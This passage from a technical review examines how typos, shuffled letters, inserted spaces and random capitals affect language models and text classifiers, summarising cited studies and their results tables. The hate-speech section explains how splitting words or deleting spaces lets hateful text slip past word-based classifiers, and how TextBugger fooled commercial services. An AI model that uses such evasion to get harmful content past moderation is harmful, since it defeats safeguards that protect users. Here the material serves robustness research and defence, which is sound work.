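The same division of labour appeared in twelve models from eight families. The number of layers it took depended on how the model represents token order. Models with rotary position embedding, such as Llama and Qwen, needed 1 to 5 layers, while models that learn a separate embedding for each position, such as GPT-2, needed 5 to 10. The experiments used only correctly spelled words, so they explain how a model processes words split into unusual tokens but not how it handles swapped letters.

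*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) studied that repair directly. It identified "typo neurons", which respond to misspelled input, and found that those in the early and late layers fix typos using nearby text, while those in the middle layers do the core of the repair using the wider context. The attention heads involved, the separate units of a layer's attention, also drew on the context broadly instead of focusing on particular tokens. These heads mattered more in smaller models.

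Recovering a word from its letters and guessing it from its context are different abilities, and an accuracy score doesn't separate them. In *Close or Cloze?*, Moffett and Dhingra designed a word-recovery task with nine kinds of attack to isolate the ability to use letters. The difference matters for sentiment classification because context helps least with the words that decide the label. In "The acting was awufl", the context suggests an adjective of judgement, but "superb" would fit as well as "awful". A model that can't recover the word from its letters can only infer the sentiment from the rest of the review.

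### Heavy typos and shuffled letters

Older work suggested that models can recover from a good deal of damage to text. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) asked GPT-4 to restore scrambled text and to answer questions from it, and reported that the model could handle such text almost perfectly. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) compared shuffling characters with shuffling whole tokens, and found that models generally handled shuffled tokens better.

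In their main experiments, Zhuo and colleagues extended the question to newer models, testing 14 combinations of model and reasoning mode. They perturbed 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the words with at least three letters and left the instructions unchanged. In the shuffle condition, they put all the letters of each chosen word in random order.

The typo condition is much harsher than its name suggests because it makes four edits in a row to every chosen word: it deletes an inner letter, replaces a character with a similar-looking or nearby one, swaps two adjacent characters, and inserts a random letter. "Plot" could become "pot", "pkt", "kpt" and then "kpat".

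| Model | Clean | Typos, 30% of words | Typos, all words | Shuffled, 30% of words | Shuffled, all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 91.9 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 87.5 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 50.3 | 3.3 | 85.7 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 79.8 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 71.6 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0 | 17.2 | 0.6 | 26.5 | 0.8 |

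The figures are percentages of problems solved, and the Qwen3 rows are for the models with extended reasoning switched off. DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell by only four points when every eligible word was an anagram, though most people would read such text very slowly. Every model did poorly when all eligible words contained typos.

Of the three edits covered here, only the swap appears in these experiments, and the typo columns mix it with three other operations, so they don't isolate the effect of swapped letters. The shuffle columns come closer, though shuffling is an extreme form of swapping. Zhuo and colleagues also ran the four typo operations separately. Deletion did the most damage, insertion did the least, and the swap fell in between. No single operation cut performance by more than 40%, even at the highest rates.

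The researchers propose that shuffling does less harm because it keeps all the letters, while deleting and replacing letters destroys information. This seems right, and it would also explain why swaps are milder than deletions. They suggest that models can read shuffled words because rotary position embedding represents neighbouring positions similarly, so attention can treat the letters of a word as a group whatever their order. They didn't test this, and it can't fully explain the results, because all the models in the table use some form of rotary position embedding, yet their scores with every eligible word shuffled range from 0.8% to 90.4%.

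Language models can also recover by writing out a corrected version of the problem before solving it. With typos in 30% of words, Qwen3-30B rewrote the problem in 97% of its answers. It solved 70% of the problems it rewrote correctly and 4% of those it rewrote with errors.

Ordering the model to rewrite the text made almost no difference compared with forbidding it to (48.7% against 47.6%), so a correct rewrite is mostly a sign that the model had already recovered the words. The rewritten text also came out in whole words or word pieces rather than letter by letter, which suggests that the model repairs the words internally before it writes anything. Rewriting helped more when 30% of words were shuffled (76.0% against 68.8%).

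This matters for classification because a classifier usually returns only a label. It cannot write out a corrected text first, so any repair has to happen in its layers.

### How the effect spreads through the layers

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured how edits change a model's output, its internal values and its attention. They used 300 sequences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, with four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. None of these was acting as a classifier; they simply continued the text. The six perturbations were:

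- replacing characters with random ones
- replacing characters with neighbouring keys
- replacing tokens with random ones
- replacing words with random ones
- replacing words with synonyms
- shuffling the tokens within a stretch of text

None of these is the same as inserting a space, uppercasing a random letter or swapping letters. The keyboard typos come closest because they also break a word into unfamiliar pieces, but they replace a letter instead of moving it. The random characters include capitals, but rarely the capital of the letter they replace. The shuffling leaves every token intact, so it has little in common with swapping letters.

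Replacing 5% of characters with ones from neighbouring keys substantially changed the smallest GPT-2's continuation. The edit distance between the continuations of the clean and altered texts, divided by the length of the longer continuation, was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing 5% of tokens with random ones gave a distance of 0.18.

Keyboard typos raised the average negative log-likelihood from 3.9 on clean text to 5.9. This measure rises as the model gives lower probability to the tokens that actually come next, and the increase corresponds to a fall from about 1 in 50 per token to about 1 in 370.

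The comparison between typos and token replacement is not entirely fair, because the typo rate is per character and the replacement rate is per token. At 5% per character, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing a typo. Much of the gap between their effects may come from typos damaging more words.

The perturbations also rank differently on the two output measures. At a rate of 30%, keyboard typos changed the continuation more than random tokens did (0.80 against 0.58), but random tokens gave the worse log-likelihood (8.6 against 7.2).

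Chan and colleagues compared the model's values at each layer for the clean and the altered text. Random characters and keyboard typos left the least similarity, while shuffled tokens kept a good deal. However, when an altered word splits into four tokens instead of one, everything after it moves three places along, so the comparison matches values for different words. The low similarity therefore reflects both real changes in representation and this shift, as the researchers acknowledge. Anyone who repeats the measurement with inserted spaces or swaps will have the same problem unless they line up the words first.

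They also estimated in how many independent directions the internal values vary. Typos and random characters, at the higher rates, lowered this number in GPT-2's early layers, and random tokens raised it most. This suggests garbled spelling and wrong words disturb the model in different ways.

They measured how widely each of the 144 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 spreads its attention before and after 30% perturbation. After the edits, heads that continue repeated sequences tended to spread their attention more widely than other heads did, while heads that attend to the previous token tended to spread theirs less widely. Both correlations were weak for keyboard typos (0.31 and −0.22) and much stronger for shuffled tokens (0.61 and −0.67). These correlations describe how attention shifted but don't establish whether the shift caused the errors.

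To test for causes, the researchers copied clean values into individual heads during a perturbed run and measured how far the output recovered. This requires both texts to have the same number of tokens, so they could use it only for random and shuffled tokens. The output recovered most when they copied clean values into heads that tend to pass on the tokens they attend to. It is still untested whether the same heads matter when a swapped letter turns one token into four.

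## Inserting spaces inside words

The basic algorithm makes one split in one word:

1. List the words that are long enough to split.
2. Pick one of them at random.
3. Draw a whole number i from 1 to n − 1, where n is the number of letters in the word.
4. Insert a space after letter i.

"Awful" has five letters, so the possible results are "a wful", "aw ful", "awf ul" and "awfu l". If a program also allows i = 0, a fifth of its edits to "awful" will put the space in front of the word, where there is one already, leaving the word intact.

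The tester chooses the minimum length of words to split. *NLPerturbator* (2024), a tool for testing models that write code from English instructions, splits only words of more than three characters. It has a separate rule for extra spaces between words, which is sensible because a double space doesn't split any words.

### Variants

Testers can split one word, split many words once each, give every gap between letters its own chance of a space, or put a space after every letter. Here is the film review under each scheme:

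| Variant | Example |
|---|---|
| One split in one word | The acting was aw ful and the plot made no sense. |
| One split in every content word | The act ing was aw ful and the pl ot ma de no sen se. |
| 30% chance per gap | Th e act in g was a wful an d the plo t made n o sen se. |
| Space after every letter | T h e a c t i n g w a s a w f u l a n d t h e p l o t m a d e n o s e n s e. |

*The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets the chance of inserting a space at each gap. It measures the word fragmentation rate, which is the number of inserted spaces divided by the number of gaps where a space could go. The review has 28 gaps between letters, so a rate of 0.3 means about eight extra spaces. At that rate, "awful" stays whole in 24% of draws and an eight-letter word in 8%. The rule treats any unbroken run of characters as a word, so it can also split numbers, such as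 "48" into "4 8".

augmenty, a Python library for altering text, contains the most extreme variant. It goes through the text word by word and, with a probability set by the user, puts a space between all the characters of a word. Its documentation points out that writers have used letter spacing for emphasis, as in "e m p h a s i s", so a spaced-out word isn't always an error. If the rule spaces out every word and leaves the original gaps one space wide, as in the last row of the table, nothing marks where one word ends and the next begins. Widening the original gaps to two or three spaces would fix this for the reader.

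The whitespace perturbation in NL-Augmenter, Dhole and colleagues' library, randomly removes spaces as well as adding them, so its results don't show the effect of insertion alone. Dhole and colleagues describe it without giving a default probability for either change. niacin, another Python library, has separate functions for adding and removing whitespace. Tran also offers word splitting as a separate edit. He checked whether edits keep the meaning and reports a rate of 0.74 for word-level edits, but that figure also covers typos, dropped words and synonyms.

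### Why a space matters more to a model than to a reader

A reader who sees "aw ful" in a sentence easily joins the halves, because "ful" isn't a word and the sentence needs an adjective. Most tokenizers end a token at every space, so the model receives fragments instead of the whole word.

When Li and colleagues asked readers to mark anything suspicious in texts altered by TextBugger, the readers spotted inserted spaces more often than any of the attack's other edits. Even so, an inserted space seldom stops anyone from understanding the text.

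Split words also occur in real text. A typist can hit the space bar too early. Software that extracts text from a PDF can turn a line break in the middle of a word into a space, and software that reads scanned pages can mistake a wide gap between letters for a word boundary. Tong and colleagues give the example of "international" becoming "int er nation al". Some people split words on purpose to get an insult past a filter. Line breaks usually fall between syllables, so they produce "ter rible" much more often than "t errible", while the random rule produces both equally often.

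### When the halves are words

Most splits leave at least one half that isn't a word, and the reader repairs them easily. Some produce two real words. For example, "demeanor" can become "demean or", and "therapist" can become "the rapist". A random split produces these results one time in seven for "demeanor" and one time in eight for "therapist", because each comes from only one of the gaps between letters.

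Inserting a space that splits a word into two real words doesn't necessarily change the correct label. For example, "my therapist was very kind" becomes "my the rapist was very kind", which is ungrammatical enough for most readers to work out what happened. A toxicity classifier may still react to "rapist", which would be an error.

In other sentences, the new words fit and change the meaning. "The humour is nowhere to be found" is a complaint, but one of the six ways to split "nowhere" gives "The humour is now here to be found", which sounds like praise. If a classifier then switches from negative to positive, the test wrongly counts this as a failure, even though most people would also read the new sentence as positive.

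Li and colleagues tried to avoid such cases by splitting only words shorter than six characters, since long words are more likely to break into two real ones. But their own examples, "f oolish", "awfull y" and "clich es", break this rule because they all come from seven-letter words. The limit also excludes useful targets such as "terrible" and still allows "aloud" to become "a loud".

A dictionary check is probably better. The program looks up both halves and draws again if both are words. This rejects "now here" and "the rapist" but correctly keeps "un funny", which a reader still understands as an insult to the film. A word-level model receives an unknown word followed by "funny", and if it then classifies the review as positive, the test has found a real weakness.

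### Split words and hate-speech classifiers

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) give the clearest measurements of how space insertion affects classifiers in *All You Need is "Love"*. They rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier papers and tried several ways of getting hateful text past them. One was to split every content word (such as a noun or verb, but not "the" or "of") at a random place.

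The classifiers came from four collections of text:

- about 116,000 Wikipedia comments, of which 13,590 were personal attacks
- about 25,000 tweets labelled as hateful, merely offensive or neither, of which 1,430 were hateful
- about 16,000 tweets, of which 5,013 were racist or sexist
- about 2,400 tweets about refugees and Muslims, of which 414 were hateful

Two of the classifiers used character n-grams, which are all the sequences of one to five characters in the text. The other five used words. One of these was a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weights for words and short phrases, and the other four were neural networks.

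The scores below are F1 scores for the hateful class. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are hateful with the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags. It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either share is low. CNN+GRU and LSTM are types of neural network.

| Classifier | Training texts | Clean | Words split | Words split, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
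| Multilayer perceptron, characters | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression, words | Hateful, offensive or neither | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| CNN+GRU, words | Hateful against all other tweets | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| CNN+GRU, words | Racist or sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| CNN+GRU, words | Refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| LSTM, words | Racist or sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

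Splitting words had no visible effect on the character-based classifiers but severely lowered the scores of all the word-based ones. Gröndahl and colleagues altered only the hateful texts, so the number of false alarms stayed the same when the classifiers were not retrained. The scores fell only because the classifiers missed hateful texts they had caught before.

The character-based classifiers held up because inserting a space leaves most of a word's n-grams intact. "Terrible" contains 30 sequences of one to five letters. A split in the middle destroys only the ten that cross the gap, and a split anywhere else destroys fewer. A word-based classifier loses "terrible" altogether. However, switching two inner letters in each word lowered the character-based classifiers' scores from 0.75 to 0.60 and 0.55.

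The large differences among the word-based classifiers are harder to explain. The two CNN+GRU networks in the last rows of that type share a design, yet one fell to 0.43 and the other to 0.08, probably because they had learned different things about unknown words. In a separate experiment, Gröndahl and colleagues found that the network trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims treated the unknown-word token as a sign of harmless text, so splitting a hateful word both removed evidence of hate and added evidence that the text was harmless.

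The character-based and word-based classifiers in the table were also trained on different texts, which makes them harder to compare. But the training data can't explain all of the difference between them, since inserting spaces made the word-based classifiers perform much worse on all the Twitter collections.

### Removing spaces instead

Gröndahl and colleagues also tried the opposite edit, deleting every space. A word-based classifier then receives the whole comment as one unknown word, and all five scored 0.00 or 0.01. Inserting spaces leaves the short function words intact and produces some halves that the classifier may recognize.

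The character-based classifiers fell from 0.75 to 0.54 and 0.56. The researchers suggest that deleting spaces hurts them more than inserting spaces because it removes every n-gram that includes the start or end of a word, and these may be especially informative. This is also a reason to test the two edits separately, since a rule that both adds and removes spaces can make a character-based classifier look sensitive to split words when only the joined words lowered its score.

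Deleting spaces is also harder on the reader. "Theactingwasawful" takes some effort to read, although Gröndahl and colleagues argue that changing only the spaces in an English sentence rarely produces a different grammatical sentence. Their claim is about whole sentences without spaces, but it fits the observation that few random splits change the meaning as splitting "nowhere" into "now here" does.

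### What retraining restored

For the last column of the table, Gröndahl and colleagues added a copy of every training text with its words randomly split. The word-based classifiers recovered to within 0.06 to 0.10 of their scores on clean text. For instance, the score of the CNN+GRU network trained on refugee tweets rose from 0.08 to 0.63.

The researchers had expected retraining to help less, because the number of ways to split a text grows far too quickly for training to cover them all. In the film review, splitting each of the five content words once gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 720 versions, and longer texts have many more. However, a word-based classifier only needs to be trained on the halves of each word, not on every version of the text, and "awful" has only eight halves: "a", "wful", "aw", "ful", "awf", "ul", "awfu" and "l". A hateful word that is common in the training set will appear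 in most of its possible splits, which is probably why retraining worked so well.

It did not help the character-based classifiers, whose scores on split text fell from 0.75 to 0.71. Inserted spaces had not lowered their scores to begin with. A simpler defence for these classifiers is to delete all spaces from both the training texts and the incoming texts. Inserted spaces then have no effect, and the scores were 0.74 and 0.72. This defence would not work for a word-based classifier, which needs spaces to tell where words begin and end.

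Retraining on text with all spaces deleted failed for the word-based classifiers. Their best score on such text was 0.02, because each comment becomes a single word, which almost never appears twice. The character-based classifiers returned to 0.75 and 0.76.

### TextBugger's inserted space

TextBugger keeps the most damaging of its five edits for each word it attacks, and Li and colleagues counted how often it chose each one. On film reviews, it most often inserted a space when attacking Microsoft's and Amazon's sentiment services, but most often replaced a character with a similar-looking one when attacking IBM Watson and Facebook's fastText. That replacement was also the most common choice against all the toxicity classifiers.

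In one example, Amazon's service rated a review 100% negative. After TextBugger changed "weak" to "wea k" and replaced a character in each of two other words, including "terrible", the service rated it 89% positive. It's unclear how much the space contributed, because Li and colleagues report success rates only for all five types of edit together.

The same is true of their random baseline, which modified 10% of the words in each text regardless of their importance. On film reviews, the random baseline succeeded in 0.8% to 2.7% of cases against three classifiers they had trained themselves, while TextBugger succeeded in 80% to 95%. These figures suggest that a few random edits do little harm to a long review, but they don't show whether this holds for inserted spaces in particular.

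Inserting spaces worked very well against two of the services, but it was also among the easiest edits to undo. When Li and colleagues ran the altered film reviews through a commercial spelling checker, it corrected a larger share of the inserted spaces than of any other edit.

### Current language models

Recent tests of large language models rarely measure the effect of inserted spaces separately. The main results of *Brittlebench*, for example, give only the largest performance drop caused by any perturbation in a group, so readers can learn little from them about split words. Tong and colleagues measure the effect of inserted spaces separately, but on tasks other than classification.

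The researchers gave each model two versions of a document. In one task they asked which lines were missing from the second version, and in another they asked which lines were new. The documents were 100 legal contracts, 100 code changes from GitHub and 100 long lists of school maths problems. The researchers raised the fragmentation rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and scored the answers with a version of F1.

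Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku performed worse when spaces were inserted at moderate rates, then partly recovered as the text approached a space after every letter. GPT-5.2 changed the least, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had the deepest dip when looking for missing lines. Grok-4.1-Fast, however, mostly got worse as more spaces were added, and DeepSeek-V3 did poorly throughout.

Tong and colleagues propose that a model can process text as whole words or as single letters, and that neither method works well on a mixture of whole words and irregular fragments. Their evidence includes an experiment in which three worked examples in the prompt did not remove the dip for Gemini, so a simple misunderstanding of the task is unlikely to explain it.

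Another experiment allowed a space only after the first letter of each word. The dip and recovery mostly disappeared on contracts and maths problems, which the researchers attribute to the regular pattern. But this rule inserts at most one space per word, filling only one of the four gaps in a five-letter word, so the text never gets close to having a space after every letter, where the recovery had appeared. The smaller number of spaces could explain the result as well as their regular placement. A fairer comparison would keep the number of spaces the same and vary only their positions.

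Finding a missing line requires a model to match the exact wording of two documents, but most classification does not. Another test is closer to classification because the models only had to understand a text. They solved single maths problems with inserted spaces, without extended reasoning. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku stayed near their best possible score at every fragmentation rate, and only Gemini showed the dip. The stronger models would therefore probably also classify a review correctly with a few split words in it, though small dedicated classifiers might not.

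DeepSeek-V3 often returned invalid output at high fragmentation rates. A program scoring a classification test might record such output as a wrong label, although the model gave no label. Tests of language models on heavily split text should therefore also check that the answers are usable.

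## Randomly uppercasing letters

Random uppercasing capitalizes each letter independently with probability p. The default p in NL-Augmenter is 0.1. LangCheck, a Python library for testing language models, uses the same method with a default of 1.0, which capitalizes the entire text unless the tester sets a lower value.

The rule often picks a character that it can't change, such as a space, a digit, a full stop or an existing capital. The film review used throughout has 48 characters, and 37 of them are lowercase letters. At p = 0.1, the rule therefore changes 3.7 characters on average, which is 7.7% of the review instead of 10%. About 2% of draws leave the review unchanged. A review typed entirely in capitals never changes, and neither does one with no letters, such as "10/10".

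Some visible changes are also very mild. Nine of the 37 lowercase letters begin a word, so about a quarter of the edits only capitalize a word's first letter, as in "Awful", which is normal at the start of a sentence or in a headline. A tokenizer is much more likely to have an entry for "Awful" than for "awFul". A tester who wants only odd-looking capitals can exclude first letters but should report doing so, because it makes the test harsher at the same edit rate.

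Dhole and colleagues credit Wei and Zou (2019) with a similar edit, and Zhang and colleagues repeat the credit, but it is probably a mistake. Wei and Zou's method creates extra training texts with four operations, which *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) lists as synonym replacement, insertion, random swap and deletion. TextAttack's *Augmenter Recipes*, which includes code for the method, describes these as operations on whole words, and none of them changes a letter's case. In NL-Augmenter's documentation, the entry just before random uppercasing is for random word deletion, and it correctly credits Wei and Zou in the same words. Someone may have copied the sentence from one entry to the next.

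### Other ways of changing case

Several other edits go by similar names. Here is the film review under five of them:

| Variant | Example |
|---|---|
| Random capitals | The actIng was awFul and thE plot made no senSe. |
| Random toggling | the acTing was awfUl and the plot maDe no sense. |
| One word toggled | The acting was AWFUL and the plot made no sense. |
| All capitals | THE ACTING WAS AWFUL AND THE PLOT MADE NO SENSE. |
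| Alternating case | ThE AcTiNg WaS AwFuL AnD ThE PlOt MaDe No SeNsE. |

Toggling case also turns capitals into lowercase letters, and NL-Augmenter has a separate rule for it. The two rules give similar results on ordinary prose because most letters are lowercase, but they differ on names and acronyms. Random uppercasing never changes "NATO", for example, but toggling each letter with a probability of 10% changes it 34% of the time.

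*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) toggles letter case to disguise training texts, since the altered text can easily have completely different tokens from the original. It notes that the result varies most when the probability of toggling each letter, p, is 0.5. Close to p = 1, nearly every letter is toggled and the text comes out mostly in capitals, so a higher toggling rate doesn't always make the text look stranger.

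Augmenty picks characters with a set probability and makes each one upper or lower case with equal chance. On lowercase text, half of these choices change nothing, so a setting of 0.1 produces about as many capitals as 0.05 does in NL-Augmenter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) instead picks a word and toggles the case of either its first letter or all its letters, which gives "Awful" or "AWFUL" but never "awFul". TextFlint, another testing library, has a single function with options for upper, lower, title and random case, and upper case is the default. In a paper, "case changes" without further detail could refer to any of these methods.

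The choice matters because models have seen some of these forms far more often than others. Words in full capitals are common in headlines and warnings, but "awFul" is rare anywhere. Tokenizers also split the forms differently, as *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) shows. Llama-3's tokenizer keeps "running" as one token, splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING", and splits "RuNnInG" into five pieces. Gemma-2's has a single token for "RUNNING" as well as "running", but it also splits the alternating form into five. On the paper's test questions, putting everything in capitals raised Qwen2.5-7B's token count by 8%, and putting everything except the answer in alternating case raised it by more than 20%.

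At a 10% rate, most altered words contain one stray capital, which is less regular than "AWFUL" and less disruptive than "AwFuL". Results for full capitals or alternating case therefore can't substitute for results on random capitals.

### What the edit isolates

Uppercasing preserves every letter, the order of the letters and the boundaries between words. Dillitzer and colleagues give this as a condition on each character, and for a whole text x and its altered version x* it amounts to

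lower(x*) = lower(x),

where lower means "make everything lowercase". Inserting a space or swapping two different letters breaks the condition. If a classifier changes its answer after an edit that satisfies it, the classifier has used the surface form of the text, because nothing else has changed. The result doesn't say how. "awFul" may have split into unfamiliar pieces, or the capital may have worked as a cue in its own right.

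Running an uncased model alongside the cased ones takes little extra work and provides a control. The uncased model receives lower(x*), which equals lower(x), so its flip rate should be exactly zero. A nonzero rate means there is a fault in the test, such as a missing lowercasing step, randomness in the model's output, or wrongly paired texts.

NL-Augmenter's trials used four models, one of which was uncased BERT. Changing the case of letters could not lower that model's score, so averaging the effect of random capitals over all four would understate the effect on the cased models.

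The condition lower(x*) = lower(x) holds for ordinary English text but can fail in other languages. The Python function that LangCheck uses turns the German "ß" into "SS", which becomes "ss" when lowercased. It also turns the Turkish "i" into "I", which is the capital of a different Turkish letter. Uppercasing has no effect in scripts without capitals, such as Chinese and Arabic.

### Where capitals carry meaning

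Case sometimes distinguishes one word from another, as with "US" and "us" or "Polish" and "polish". This hardly matters for most reviews and comments, since readers can tell the words apart from the rest of the sentence, but it could matter for a classifier that sorts news by country or subject.

Random uppercasing seldom produces these pairs at the default rate. It turns "us" into "US" only if it capitalises both letters, which happens in 1% of draws. Words that turn into names are more common, because the rule has to capitalise the first letter and no others. "May" replaces "may" in 8% of draws, and "Polish" replaces "polish" in 6%. Uppercasing can't turn "US" into "us", but toggling and lowercasing can.

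Full capitals can also express emphasis or anger. "STOP IT" sounds more hostile than "stop it", and a person labelling comments for toxicity might reasonably treat them differently. Putting whole comments in capitals may therefore change the correct label in borderline cases. When each letter is capitalized with probability 0.1, the text almost never looks like shouting, since "awful" has a one in 100,000 chance of becoming "AWFUL". At 0.9 the chance is 59%, so high rates have the same problem as full capitals.

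People use alternating case online to mock what someone else said, so "gReAt AcTiNg" may read as sarcasm. A sentiment classifier that changes its answer from positive to negative on this phrase could be right.

### Capitals and names: a study from 2019

Capitals matter most in named entity recognition, where a model finds the names of people, places and organisations by labelling each word rather than the whole text. In *Robustness to Capitalization Errors in Named Entity Recognition*, Bodapati, Yun and Al-Onaizan (2019) tested three kinds of model widely used before the current generation. They trained each on normally written text, then tested it on the original test set and on copies in all lowercase and all capitals.

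The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100 for two English collections. The linear model uses hand-designed features. BiLSTM is a neural network that processes the sentence in both directions, and the third model adds word representations from ELMo, an early language model.

| Model | Collection | Original | Lowercase | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | CoNLL-2003 | 89.2 | 57.8 | 75.2 |
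| BiLSTM | CoNLL-2003 | 90.8 | 0.4 | 52.3 |
| ELMo | CoNLL-2003 | 92.0 | 34.8 | 71.6 |
| Linear | OntoNotes 5.0 | 81.7 | 37.4 | 15.1 |
| BiLSTM | OntoNotes 5.0 | 87.6 | 38.9 | 15.5 |
| ELMo | OntoNotes 5.0 | 88.7 | 66.6 | 48.9 |

The BiLSTM found almost no names in lowercased CoNLL text. Uppercasing hurt performance less than lowercasing on CoNLL but more on OntoNotes, so neither edit is harder in general. CoNLL-2003 consists of news stories with headlines in capitals, which probably helped models trained on it handle uppercase text.

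One of the test tweets was "OHIO IS STUPID I HATE IT". The BiLSTM didn't recognise "OHIO" as a place, although "Ohio" occurs fifteen times in its training data.

Bodapati and colleagues compared three remedies. The first is an uncased model, which they call caseless. The second, truecasing, uses another program to predict the proper capitals before the text reaches the model. The third, data augmentation, adds lowercase and all-capitals copies of the training sentences. For the BiLSTM on CoNLL-2003 English, the caseless version scored 85.7 on all three test sets (original, lowercase and all capitals), and truecasing scored 84.6. Augmentation scored 90.4 on the original text, almost as high as the model without it, 85.3 in lowercase and 83.8 in capitals.

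Ignoring case hurt performance more in other languages. The caseless BiLSTM lost 9.7 points on German, where every noun is capitalized, compared with 5.1 on English. It can also miss names that depend on case. In "Someone come with me to Raging Waters on Monday", the caseless model missed the water park, while the ordinary and augmented models both found it.

Augmentation also helped on real tweets, where capitalization is already unreliable. When the three models were trained on news and tested on tweets, it raised their scores by 3.0 to 3.8 points. The best score was still only 34.6, so capitalization was a small part of what made tweets difficult.

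These models are old, and their task is one where a capital letter is direct evidence for the answer. A sentiment classifier should depend on case much less, and in the comparison of 41 language models described earlier, lowercasing requests did no measurable harm. The 2019 experiments also used whole texts in one case. Random capitals would usually leave "Ohio" recognisable but would make some ordinary words look like names, and the study reports no scores for that. The closest idea in work from the same year is in *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized* (2019), which lowercased a random half of the training sentences. It lowercased whole sentences, though, so the training data would not have included randomly capitalised forms such as "acTing".

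### Attention and capitals in current models

Dillitzer and colleagues tested 13 recent models, four of which also accept images. They wanted to know whether capital letters attract a model's attention mechanism the way they attract a reader's eye.

The experiments used 15 fixed patterns of case and no random ones. Most patterns put the benchmark's correct answer in a different case from the rest of the text. In a multiple-choice question, for instance, the correct option might appear in capitals and everything else in lowercase.

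In Qwen2.5-7B, writing the target in capitals raised its share of attention by about 2.1 percentage points, and alternating case raised it by about 2.8. The pattern was similar in all seven text models that answer without extended reasoning, but less consistent in the models that accept images.

Fragmentation could explain part of this. The researchers add up the attention to all the target's tokens, so a target that splits into more tokens may collect more. To check, they selected short sentences in which the case change left the tokenization stable, and the share still rose by 2.4 points for alternating case and 0.5 for capitals. They say the token IDs were also unchanged, which can't be right, because a model given identical IDs computes identical attention. If only the number of tokens stayed the same, the check supports an effect beyond fragmentation, though a fairly small one for capitals.

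In another experiment, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B which single word in each of 500 sentences had received its primary focus. It named the target word 12.6% of the time in normal case, 93% when that word was in capitals and the rest in lowercase, and 35% when that word was in capitals and the rest in alternating case. Capitals stand out more when there are few others around. Random uppercasing spreads them over many words, so it probably doesn't pull attention towards any one word as strongly.

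#### Accuracy

More attention to the answer didn't always mean more correct answers. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Normal case | All capitals | Answer in capitals, rest lowercase | Answer alternating, rest lowercase | Answer lowercase, rest alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.5 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 18.5 | 21.0 |
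| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6 | 28.1 | 44.4 | 21.1 | 28.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 14.5 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.2 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.9 | 23.9 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 25.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.8 | 29.7 | 45.1 | 22.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.1 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 32.6 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7 | 51.7 | 61.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 |

The large gains in the middle column are weak evidence of robustness because the correct option is written in capitals. A model that tends to pick uppercase options will score higher without any improvement in how it handles the question. Dillitzer and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of case and don't propose it as a way to improve accuracy.

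Full capitals give no such hint, and they lowered scores by at most 1.5 points. Capitalising the first letter of every word changed scores by no more than 1.2 points in either direction. These changes are much smaller than the steep drop in the 2019 study, although answering questions depends less on capitals than finding names does.

Writing the correct answer in alternating case lowered accuracy in five of the seven models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 72.7% to 41.9%. The researchers argue that alternating case disrupts the meaning of the words. But the models may also have avoided the correct option because it looked different from the others. On SQuADv2, where the model answers from a passage and has no options to compare, alternating case lowered F1 by at most 2.8 points. This small drop fits the second explanation better, at least for the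 largest drops in accuracy.

The last column of the table is the closest to heavy random uppercasing, because nearly all of the text is in mixed case. The average change across the seven models was −0.2 points on MMLU-Pro and −4.3 on ARC-Challenge. The ARC scores move in steps of about 0.85 points, which implies only about 117 questions, so 4.3 points is five questions. The true drop may be somewhat larger, because only the correct answer was in plain lowercase, which could have served as a hint.

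If these models can mostly handle a question in alternating case, randomly capitalizing one letter in ten should reduce their accuracy only slightly. This is an inference from a different edit on a different task, and it does not cover small cased classifiers.

#### Tokenizers and reasoning

Dillitzer and colleagues also averaged the results by type of tokenizer. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points for models with byte pair encoding and by 1.0 for models with SentencePiece, a common alternative. Some patterns raised accuracy and others lowered it, so these averages hide much of the variation in the individual scores. The spread was widest for byte pair encoding, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, and narrowest for its byte-level version, with 1.4. However, the text models with the byte-level version all belonged to the Qwen family, and the non-reasoning models with ordinary byte pair encoding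 were both Llamas, so the difference could come from the tokenizer or from any other difference between Llama and Qwen.

Case seemed to have almost no effect on two models that reason at length before answering, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions changed by less than a point, and attention to the target rose by at most 0.23 points. The researchers suggest that reasoning filters out surface features such as case.

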